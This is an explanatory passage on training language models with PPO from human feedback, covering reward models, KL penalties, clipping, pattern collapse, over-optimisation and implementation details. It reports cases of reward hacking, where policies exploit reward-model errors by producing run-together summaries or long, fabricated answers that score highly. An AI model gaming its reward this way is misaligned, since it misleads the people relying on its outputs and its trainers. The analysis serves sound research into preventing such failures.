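# Pattern collapse and instability when language models are trained on human feedback with PPO

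## How does PPO train a language model on human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its responses are better. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. A model that predicts text well does not necessarily answer questions well, so developers use RLHF to try to improve its answers.

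Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the standard algorithm in early reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but it is hard to run. A model can settle into a few output patterns that earn high scores in training but that people dislike. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) named this failure pattern collapse. Small differences in settings, code or random seed can decide whether it happens. Both problems arise from the training process, which has three stages.

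### Demonstrations, comparisons, then PPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training the pretrained model to reproduce them token by token produces the SFT model. For InstructGPT, an early and much-copied case, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 training prompts at this stage, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

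Next comes the reward model, which gives a whole response one score. It exists because people cannot read and grade responses fast enough to steer every update. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, so that one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs with a known winner. The reward model itself was an SFT model with its last layer removed and a new layer in its place that outputs a single number. It trains on the pairs with this loss, averaged over the data:

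$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that people preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, which turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the prediction rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

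The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The reward model learns to rank the kinds of responses it has seen compared, which is weaker than measuring their quality.

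PPO is the last stage of training. The model generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts in this stage, with no human labels.

### Four models at once

The PPO stage keeps four models running together, usually of similar size.

| Model | Starts as | Does it change? | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
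| Policy | the SFT model | yes | a probability for each possible next token |
| Reference model | a copy of the SFT model | no | the same probabilities as they stood before PPO |
| Reward model | the model from the second stage | no | one score for a finished response |
| Critic | usually a copy of the reward model | yes | at each token, a prediction of the reward still to come |

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the actions are tokens and the policy is the model being trained. In *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that four models of 7 billion parameters take about 14 gigabytes of memory each, or 56 in all, not counting the extra memory needed for training.

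In each round of training, the policy generates a response to every prompt in a batch. The reward model scores the responses, the reference model computes its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the critic makes its predictions. The code uses these numbers to compute a reward for each token, then uses the rewards to compute an advantage for each token. The policy and the critic then train on the batch, often for several passes, before the next round begins with new responses. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts with batches of 512 responses, four passes over each batch, and a million responses in total. Reusing a batch saves time because generating responses is slow. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found that it took more than 95% of their training time.

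### The reward, with a penalty for drift

If the score were the only reward, the policy could wander anywhere that the score was high. RLHF therefore adds a charge for moving away from the reference model. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two are identical. Computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so implementations estimate it from the tokens that the policy actually produced. For a token $y_t$, with $s_t$ standing for the prompt and the response so far, the estimate is a difference of log-probabilities:

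$$k_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The reward for each token is then

$$r_t = -\beta k_t \quad \text{for every token but the last}, \qquad r_T = R - \beta k_T \quad \text{for the last},$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

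Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a blog post from the company behind a widely used library of open models, has an example small enough to follow by hand. The prompt is the single word "usually". The response is three tokens long: a comma, "he" and "would". Before any training, policy and reference model are the same, so all three differences are zero and the only reward is the score. After an update, the differences might be -0.3315, -0.0426 and 0.6351. In plain probabilities, the comma has become less likely (from 3.6% to 2.6%), "he" has barely moved, and "would" has become nearly twice as likely (from 2.1% to 3.9%). Say that the reward model gives the response 0.4, and take the post's coefficient of 0.15:

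- comma: $-0.15 \times (-0.3315) \approx 0.050$
- "he": $-0.15 \times (-0.0426) \approx 0.006$
- "would": $0.4 - 0.15 \times 0.6351 \approx 0.305$

In the post, the KL term has a plus sign, which would reward the policy for drifting from the reference model. The term is a penalty, so it has to be subtracted, as it is here and in Ivison and colleagues' formula.

The comma receives a small positive reward for having become less likely because the divergence is estimated one token at a time. A single difference can be negative, even though the average over everything the policy might generate cannot be. The penalty over these three tokens totals 0.039, so the whole response receives a reward of 0.361 instead of 0.4.

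According to Zheng and colleagues, the KL penalty discourages the policy from settling too early on one kind of response and keeps responses close to the sort of text on which the reward model was trained. It has outlasted many other ideas for the same purpose, and Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the most popular such constraint as of 2026.

### Which token deserves the credit?

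In the example, nearly all the reward goes to "would" because it came last, even though the comma may have been the better choice. Reinforcement learning researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem, and PPO uses a critic to address it.

The critic predicts, from the prompt and the response so far, how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is an estimate of how much better things turned out after it than the critic had predicted. Tokens with a positive advantage should become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. The building block is the surprise at a single token:

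$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is the token's own reward plus the change in the critic's prediction $V$ once the token is in place. (The general formula also discounts later rewards, but RLHF implementations commonly leave them at full weight.) Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out for simulated walking robots, adds up the surprises from the token onward, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

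$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

To see what $\lambda$ does, suppose an untrained critic predicts 0.1 at every point in the example and 0 once the response is over.

| | comma | "he" | "would" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.205 |
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.241 | 0.201 | 0.205 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.261 | 0.211 | 0.205 |

At $\lambda = 0$, each token's estimate is only its own surprise. The score doesn't affect the estimates for early tokens unless the critic's prediction changes when they appear, and this critic's prediction never changes. At $\lambda = 1$, each token's estimate is the sum of the rewards from that token onward, minus the critic's prediction just before that token. Errors in the critic don't bias this estimate, but it is noisy because it also includes the effects of every later token.

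$\lambda$ trades off bias from an inaccurate critic against random noise. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues considered bias worse because more samples average out noise, while a biased estimate can lead training to a poor solution however many samples there are. Huang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95, as did Ivison and colleagues. The critic is trained at the same time to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and the returns, so its targets change as the policy changes.

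### Clipping the step

With advantages in hand, one could just push the policy in the direction they indicate. The trouble is that the advantages describe responses from the policy as it stood when the batch was generated. After a few updates on the same batch the policy has changed, and the estimates are out of date. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, reported that repeated updates on one batch often led to "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy starts from the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability under the old policy, meaning the policy that generated the batch:

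$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

PPO then maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage improves the objective as its probability rises, up to 1.2 times the old value. Past that point the objective is flat and there is nothing more to gain. For a token with a negative advantage the flat part begins when the probability has fallen to 0.8 times the old value.

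The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If a good token has dropped to 0.7 times its old probability, the unclipped term is smaller, so the objective uses it and the update still raises the token's probability. Clipping removes the incentive to go too far in the favoured direction, but a single large update can still overshoot the range.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was -0.39, because on one task training left the robot much worse than random. The experiments used tiny networks and dense physical rewards, so the results explain why people chose PPO better than they predict how it behaves on text.

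Clipping and the KL penalty both hold the policy back, but they compare it with different models. Clipping compares the policy with the one that generated the current batch, so the comparison starts afresh every round. The KL penalty compares it with the SFT model, which stays fixed. Suppose that ten successive rounds each raise a token's probability by a factor of 1.2. Every step is within the clipping range, yet the token ends up about 6.2 times as likely as it was at the start. The KL penalty depends on this total change. At a coefficient of 0.15, it would now take about 0.27 off that token's reward, which is large relative to a score of 0.4. A run can therefore reach a bad policy through small steps if the score gained along the way outweighs the penalty. Lambert points out that if each batch gets only one update, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

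### One late score from a learned stand-in

In a robot simulator, the programmer defines the reward and can give it at every step. RLHF instead learns its reward from human preferences and typically gives it only once the response is complete.

The reward model gives a response a single score, after the last token. In a response that Huang and colleagues plotted, the final token carried a score of 4.50 and the rewards on all the earlier tokens were KL penalties. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) name this sparsity as a cause of inefficient and unstable learning. Zheng and colleagues attribute PPO's sensitivity to its settings to both this sparsity and the difficulty of exploring so many possible word sequences. The effect of $\lambda$ helps explain these problems. With a $\lambda$ of 0.95 and a summary of 53 tokens, the length that Huang and colleagues used, the final surprise enters the first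 token's advantage with a weight of about 7%. At several hundred tokens, the weight is almost zero. The advantages of early tokens then depend almost entirely on the critic, which is itself still learning.

The reward also comes from a model of human judgement that is often wrong. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the reward models of Huang and colleagues picked the response that people had preferred 63% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 69% at 6.9 billion. For comparison, researchers in the OpenAI summarisation project that supplied the data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

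But a reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to what happens under PPO, because PPO shifts the language model toward the responses that score highest, and some of those score high by mistake. Zheng and colleagues describe a user who wanted a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish. Their reward model gave a confident answer with factual errors a higher score than one that asked for more detail, although the human labeler had preferred the second. In PPO training, the confident answer would get the larger reward, and its tokens would become more likely despite the errors.

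## What does pattern collapse look like, and why does it happen?

Mis-scoring a single response does little harm. But when one kind of mistake earns a high reward on almost every prompt, PPO makes that kind of response more likely everywhere. Zheng and colleagues saw this in 2023 when they trained a Chinese-language model with vanilla PPO, before adding the changes that became PPO-max.

### Smooth loss, rising reward, no better answers

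They began with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had extra pretraining on Chinese text. They fine-tuned it on a million instruction examples, 600,000 of them multi-turn conversations. They built the reward model from the same base and trained it on about 30,000 pairs of responses that professional annotators had compared. For PPO, the team assembled 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about avoiding harm, though most experiments used a random subset of the Chinese data. They stopped runs once they had seen enough to compare methods. The vanilla run apparently had no KL penalty, since they test one later as an addition.

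The loss converged and the average reward rose during the run. But when people and GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with the SFT model's, they did not rate the policy more favorably as its reward increased. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the policy had learned specific patterns that earned abnormally high scores.

Neither the reward curve nor the loss curve could have revealed the collapse, because both depend on the reward model's scores, which the policy was inflating, and neither includes new human judgements. The reward curve plots those scores directly. PPO's losses depend on the advantages and on how well the critic predicts the reward, both of which derive from the same scores. If anything, a policy that repeats itself should make the reward easier for the critic to predict.

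### What to watch instead

Zheng and colleagues compared good and bad runs to find measurements that changed when the policy went wrong. The collapsed model's responses were uniformly longer and had lower perplexity, and its KL divergence from the reference model was higher. The distribution of reward scores developed a long tail.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the policy gives each token it writes a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2; at 90% it is 1.11. Low perplexity on its own responses therefore means that the policy gives most of their tokens a high probability, as one would expect of a fixed pattern. The KL divergence compares the policy with the reference model, which is the SFT model. A token to which the policy gives 90% and the SFT model 10% barely raises the perplexity, but it contributes 2.2 to the KL estimate. Together, the two measurements identify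 text that is likely under the policy but unlikely under the SFT model.

The average score doesn't show whether the scores have a long tail. Suppose 90 responses in a batch of 100 score 1, and the other 10 use a newly discovered trick and score 11. The mean is 2, twice what it would be without the trick, even though the 90 responses are no better than before.

Early in training, length and perplexity moved in much the same way under every variant that Zheng and colleagues tried, including those that later stayed stable, so early changes in these measures don't by themselves indicate collapse. They suspected a bias in the reward model. Other evidence also points to one. In the Chinese comparisons where the reward model's scores differed most from people's choices, the higher-scoring response was notably longer than the one people chose and contained fabrication to varying degrees. For a question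 about who the gymnast Zou Kai is, a response with a wrong birth date and birthplace and a longer list of achievements scored significantly higher than a short, correct one. Responses may therefore grow longer from the first step because of the reward model's bias, and a rise in length matters most when it continues and the other signs move with it.

The reward model's accuracy didn't predict the problem either. After 200 training steps, the model was about as accurate on held-out pairs as after a full pass over the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results when Zheng and colleagues used the 200-step version.

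### Summaries without spaces

The clearest example of a collapsed policy comes from the Reddit summarisation experiments of 2024 by Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face. They trained models of three sizes with four random seeds each. At the smallest size, 1 billion parameters, two runs ended with KL divergences of around 50 and 85. These runs had a higher total reward, the quantity PPO was maximising, even after the KL penalty. But GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter model.

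The verdict makes sense because the policy had started to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia(atleastonce)". A patient reader can still make out the content, but nobody would choose to read text like this.

A KL divergence of 85 is very large for a response of at most 53 tokens. It averages at least 1.6 per token, so the policy typically gave each token at least five times the probability that the SFT model would have given it. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, this drift reduced the reward by about 4.25, and the drift in the run with a KL of 50 reduced it by about 2.5. The 1-billion-parameter reward models' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 on ordinary comparison data, so the odd summaries must have scored far above normal ones to earn a higher reward after the penalty.

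The KL penalty was too small to prevent this. If the SFT model gives a response a probability of one in a million, a policy that always produces that response has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, from the SFT model. At a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty is 0.69, so switching to the response raises the total reward if the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 point above the alternatives. The comparison data almost certainly contained no summaries without spaces, so the reward model's scores for them were extrapolations.

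The judge was a language model, and the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with it on only about 40% of comparisons, against 73% and 77% for the larger ones. A policy trained to follow one of these small reward models was therefore likely to do badly with that judge even without collapsing, although run-together words are an obvious fault whatever the judge prefers. The four small reward models also differed in accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, yet only two of the runs collapsed, so a weak reward model made collapse possible but did not determine whether it happened.

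Huang and colleagues capped the length of summaries and gave a fixed score of -1 to any that failed to end within the cap, so their responses could not have lengthened to the same degree as those Zheng and colleagues saw. The pattern a policy falls into depends on how the training set-up allows it to exploit the reward.

### The point where more reward means worse text

Both cases are examples of over-optimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human comparisons would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used PPO to optimise a policy against one of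 the smaller models. Because the gold model could score every response, they could measure the true reward, as they had defined it, at each stage of training.

It rose and then fell while the stand-in's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning they fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where $R$ is the gain in true reward over the starting policy and KL is the divergence from that policy. (The formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.) The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the true reward grows early on, and $b$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The peak comes at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 1$ and two illustrative values of $b$, the gain looks like this:

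| KL divergence | Gain with $b = 0.4$ | Gain with $b = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| 20 | 1.79 (peak) | 2.46 |
| 64 | 1.35 | 3.01 |
| 106 | 0.69 | 3.09 (peak) |

With $b = 0.4$, a run that stops at a KL of 20 achieves the maximum gain. One that continues to 64 loses a quarter of that gain, but the loss doesn't show in its reward curve. Cutting $b$ by a quarter, to 0.3, moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 106. In the experiments, $b$ fell steadily as the reward model grew, while $a$ hardly changed. The size of the policy mattered much less. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, though these were the only two sizes tested.

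Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike any that the reward model saw in training, because random error in the scores would slow progress but not reverse it. If each score were the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, both following a bell curve, then picking responses with higher scores would still improve quality, by half of the gain in score on average. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of how responses can become unfamiliar. If longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will eventually produce answers far past the length at which this was true. They had seen very long answers of this kind in other experiments. The collapsed Chinese model fits this description well, and Zheng and colleagues likewise found that its responses had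 moved outside the range on which the reward model was reliable.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

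The reasoning treats alignment as picking the best of many random draws. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of $n$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the average. The KL limit restricts how selective the policy can be, and the number of comparisons restricts how many candidates can be distinguished. The tighter restriction determines the gain. A KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies raising it by about 2.3 at most. Beyond that, the policy selects on differences that the data do not support.

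In their tests, a gold model of 70 billion parameters labelled $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, a $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain and a $\ln M$ curve explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish them, though $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit better for the larger reward models. A $\sqrt{M}$ curve explained only 80.3%. Both logarithmic curves imply steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were strictly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as much data, would raise it by only 40%.

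This changes the advice about KL limits more than the account of collapse. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt, without training a policy. Choosing the best of 8,192 corresponds to a KL of about 8. That number doesn't apply to PPO, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than selection for the same improvement.

### Narrowing without a faulty reward

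Pattern collapse is different from mode collapse, although people often use the second term for what happened in these runs. Pattern collapse requires a reward model that scores bad text highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) uses "mode collapse" for the loss of diversity that reinforcement learning causes in a model's outputs. A policy that answers every request for a poem with the same good poem has undergone mode collapse, even though its reward model may have scored every poem correctly.

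Less diversity can be better. Casper and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". It does better to say "probably" every time than to say "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. For other purposes, such as balancing the number of men and women across many generated stories, the outputs need to vary.

The objective itself pushes towards narrowness. Average reward is a sum of scores weighted by probabilities, and the way to maximise such a sum is to put all the probability on the highest score. If one response scores 1.00 and another 0.99, the best policy never produces the second. A KL penalty softens this. The optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

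$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

but at a small $\beta$ the softening is slight. Take two responses that the reference model considers equally likely, and a coefficient of 0.05, as in the summarisation runs. A score advantage of 0.1 gives the better one 88% of the probability between them. An advantage of 0.5 gives it more than 99.99%. People might barely notice the difference in quality, and the scores could be perfectly accurate.

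Researchers usually track this narrowing through entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For a choice between two tokens, entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a 99% probability. Low entropy alone doesn't mean that the outputs are bad. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) show this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the critic with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. The reward came from checking the final answer, so there was no learned model of human preferences to exploit.

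Entropy fell from about 0.37 to 0.12 with one update per batch and to 0.02 with four. Average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 20% to 44% with one update and 45% with four. But when the model had 64 attempts at each problem, it solved 71% of problems at least once after training with four updates per batch, compared with 74% after training with one. Accuracy also reached 45% when the researchers added a term to hold entropy near its starting level, so the improvement did not require entropy to fall.

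The usual theoretical account of falling entropy is based on the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. Jin and colleagues credit it to 2025 work by Liu and by Cui and colleagues. Suppose one token has a probability of 80% and a single alternative has the other 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.50. If the likely token has a positive advantage, training might raise its probability to 90%, and entropy drops to 0.33. If the advantage favours the alternative, the likely token might fall to 70%, and entropy rises to 0.61. Entropy therefore declines when training mostly rewards tokens that were already likely, as is often the case in a model that starts out competent.

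Jin and colleagues emphasize the sign of the advantage. An update with a positive advantage raises the sampled token's probability and lowers that of all the others, and likely tokens are sampled most often. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and at 0.88 when they used only zero or negative advantages. They also compared two ways of limiting updates. Targeting tokens with high covariance kept entropy at 0.21, while dropping a small random subset of positive-advantage tokens kept it at 0.06. Standard training with the same number of updates ended at 0.02. Covariance seems to identify the tokens that matter most for entropy, but both methods reached 45% accuracy on mathematics, so targeting those tokens brought no visible gain there.

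### Which of these problems could better training fix?

In a 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues divided the weaknesses of RLHF into "tractable" and "fundamental" problems. They call a problem tractable if improved methods could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is "no longer a form of RLHF." Better practice may reduce a fundamental problem, but developers have to avoid RLHF or add other safeguards to deal with what remains. They say the distinction is not sharp.

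Under this scheme, gaming an imperfect reward counts as a fundamental problem, because reinforcement learning may find any errors the reward model has. Unstable optimisation counts as tractable. The survey traces it to several sources, including the randomness of exploration and biased value functions (the critic, in PPO). Mode collapse also counts as tractable, because developers could use forms of reinforcement learning that aim for a target distribution of outputs.

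Actual failures are hard to sort this way, as the run-together summaries show. Giving unreadable text a high score is an error in the reward model, which makes it a fundamental problem. But all four seeds used reward models of the same size and accuracy, and two runs moved much further toward such text than the others. Stabler optimisation might have prevented this in those two runs, but the error would have remained, and a longer run could still have exploited it. The labels fit causes better than incidents, and pattern collapse usually has a cause of each kind.

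Over-optimisation appears on both of the survey's lists. The fundamental problem is reward hacking, and the tractable one is deciding how long to train against a reward model before collecting new human comparisons. If developers wait too long, the policy reaches regions where the reward model's scores are unreliable, and they will have trouble noticing without human labels from those regions. This fits the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. A better reward model or fresh labels can move the peak further out, and developers who monitor a run well can stop it near the peak, but none of these removes the decline that follows.

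The mathematics experiments support calling mode collapse "tractable", since entropy could stay at its original level with no loss of accuracy. The objection is that narrowing follows from maximising average reward, so a full cure would require replacing the objective as well as improving the optimiser. A method with a new objective could still count as RLHF for Casper and colleagues, who define it broadly as collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it and optimising a policy. If RLHF instead means maximising a reward model's score, with or without a KL penalty, mode collapse would belong on the list of fundamental problems.

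## Why can small implementation details decide whether a run succeeds?

Two of the four smallest summarisation runs collapsed, although the four differed only in random seed. PPO is prone to such divergent outcomes because the policy generates its own training data. Each update therefore affects the next batch, whereas the human-written answers used in supervised fine-tuning stay the same whatever the last update did. The critic trains on the batch the policy generates, and its predictions affect the update after that, so an early error can grow. PPO also relies on ratios and differences between models that start out identical, and even a small numerical discrepancy is large relative to a quantity that should be close to zero.

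### Rebuilding OpenAI's 2019 code

In October 2023 Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra tried to find out which details matter by rebuilding OpenAI's first RLHF code for language models, released in 2019. Their Hugging Face post about the work is also the source of the worked example of the KL penalty. To compare the two versions directly, they had to run the original, which needed an outdated version of TensorFlow and one particular machine with eight graphics processors. Some of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, so they substituted similar datasets. Their PyTorch version produced learning curves nearly identical to OpenAI's on tasks that reward a positive tone or vivid description in 24-token responses.

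They left out the summarisation tasks. One run took almost four days and cost roughly $3,000, at about $31 an hour, and training was brittle. The reward went up, but the model overfitted, and they could not reproduce the "smart copier" behaviour that OpenAI had reported. The close match therefore covers only the easier half of the original work.

### One constant in two places

Matching the curves required changing the optimiser, the code that uses gradients to update the model's parameters. Both versions used Adam, which keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, $m_t$, and of the squared gradient, $v_t$. Adam divides $m_t$ by the square root of $v_t$, so parameters with large and small gradients get steps of similar size. A small constant, epsilon ($\varepsilon$), keeps the result from becoming too large when gradients are tiny.

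Both averages start at zero, so Adam scales them up during the first steps. PyTorch adds epsilon after this correction and TensorFlow adds it before. Written in the same form, with $\alpha$ as the learning rate, the two updates are

$$\text{TensorFlow:}\quad \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{PyTorch:}\quad \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

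where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change and $t$ counts the steps. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, PyTorch's effective epsilon is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ at the first step, against a constant $10^{-5}$ in TensorFlow. It reaches $3 \times 10^{-6}$ by step 100 and $8 \times 10^{-6}$ by step 1,000, so the gap is widest at the start. The first step for a single parameter, as a share of the learning rate, works out like this:

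| Size of gradient | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 24% |
| 0.00001 | 50% | 3% |

The difference hardly affects parameters with large gradients, but those with very small gradients, whose direction may be mostly noise, move up to 16 times as far in this example.

To measure the effect, Huang, Liu and von Werra recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's code, fed them to their own code, and compared the policies after two epochs of training.

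| | OpenAI's original | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the old policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Clipping was 4.4 times as frequent with PyTorch's Adam, and some ratios still overshot the range of 0.8 to 1.2 by a wide margin.

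The two optimisers performed about equally well with the small GPT-2 model. GPT-2 XL, the largest of that family, was more sensitive. Its KL divergence and reward scores spiked under PyTorch's Adam, and one seed on the sentiment task reached a KL of 17.5, although the code adjusts the penalty to aim for 6. Huang, Liu and von Werra interpret this as over-optimisation. Their evidence consists of training curves, which show instability more clearly than they show worse text. The discrepancy also does not always make a run fail. The 2024 summarisation experiments by Huang and colleagues used a close variant of Adam with the same epsilon, and their larger models trained well.

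### Keeping the bookkeeping honest

Several other details, including the sampling temperature, affect whether PPO's calculations are valid. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and generation code usually divides the logits by a temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two tokens are one logit apart, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but 81% and 19% at 0.7, the setting in the 2024 runs. PPO has to divide by the same temperature when it computes log-probabilities, or it will train one distribution on samples from another.

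This mismatch causes drift even when every token has the same small positive advantage. If the probabilities matched, the updates would cancel on average, because the more likely token is sampled more often but each sample produces a smaller update. When they differ, the updates push the 73% probability towards 81%. The next round then samples from this sharper policy at temperature 0.7 again, and the gap reopens. In an informal test, Huang, Liu and von Werra found that without the division, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

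Dropout causes a different mismatch because it switches off a random part of the network on each pass. This often helps a model generalise, but it interferes with PPO. PPO divides a token's probability on one pass by its probability on an earlier pass, and before any update this ratio should be exactly 1. With dropout, an unchanged model might give a token 50% on the first pass and 38% on the next. The ratio is then 0.76, which is outside the clipping range, and the KL term penalises the policy for noise. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off during PPO and, for consistency, during the two earlier training stages.

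The choice of padding token can decide whether a model learns to end its responses. Responses in a batch have different lengths, so the code pads the shorter ones, and supervised fine-tuning ignores the padding. A common shortcut is to pad with the end-of-text token, which marks a finished response. Fine-tuning then ignores the real endings too, and the model never learns to stop. With a separate padding token, the final models in the 2024 experiments always learned to end their summaries.

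A response without an end-of-text token also has no meaningful reward. The reward model learns to score a response only at that token, and its outputs at other tokens are by-products of training. For one summary that Huang and colleagues printed, it output -4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. A response cut off at the length limit would receive one of these by-product values, so the code gives it a fixed reward of -1 instead.

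Giving unfinished responses a score of -1 makes the score well defined and discourages rambling, though it is a penalty only if finished responses score higher. In another of their examples, a reward model gave the SFT model's complete summary -3.4 and the PPO model's 2.9. Early in training, a policy could have scored higher by failing to stop (-1) than by finishing the SFT model's summary (-3.4).

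Apart from the informal temperature test, the case for these four details rests on reasoning. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how often each mistake would make a run fail.

### Too few digits

Low numerical precision can also disturb these ratios. Many training programs save memory by storing numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) ran PPO on five models of 70 to 410 million parameters, each on three collections of text. In models under 200 million parameters, bfloat16 produced probability ratios above a million within the first optimisation steps. Haque and colleagues switched every tensor in the PPO stage to 32-bit numbers, skipped any small batch whose average ratio exceeded 5, and restored the previous weights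 if an update produced invalid numbers.

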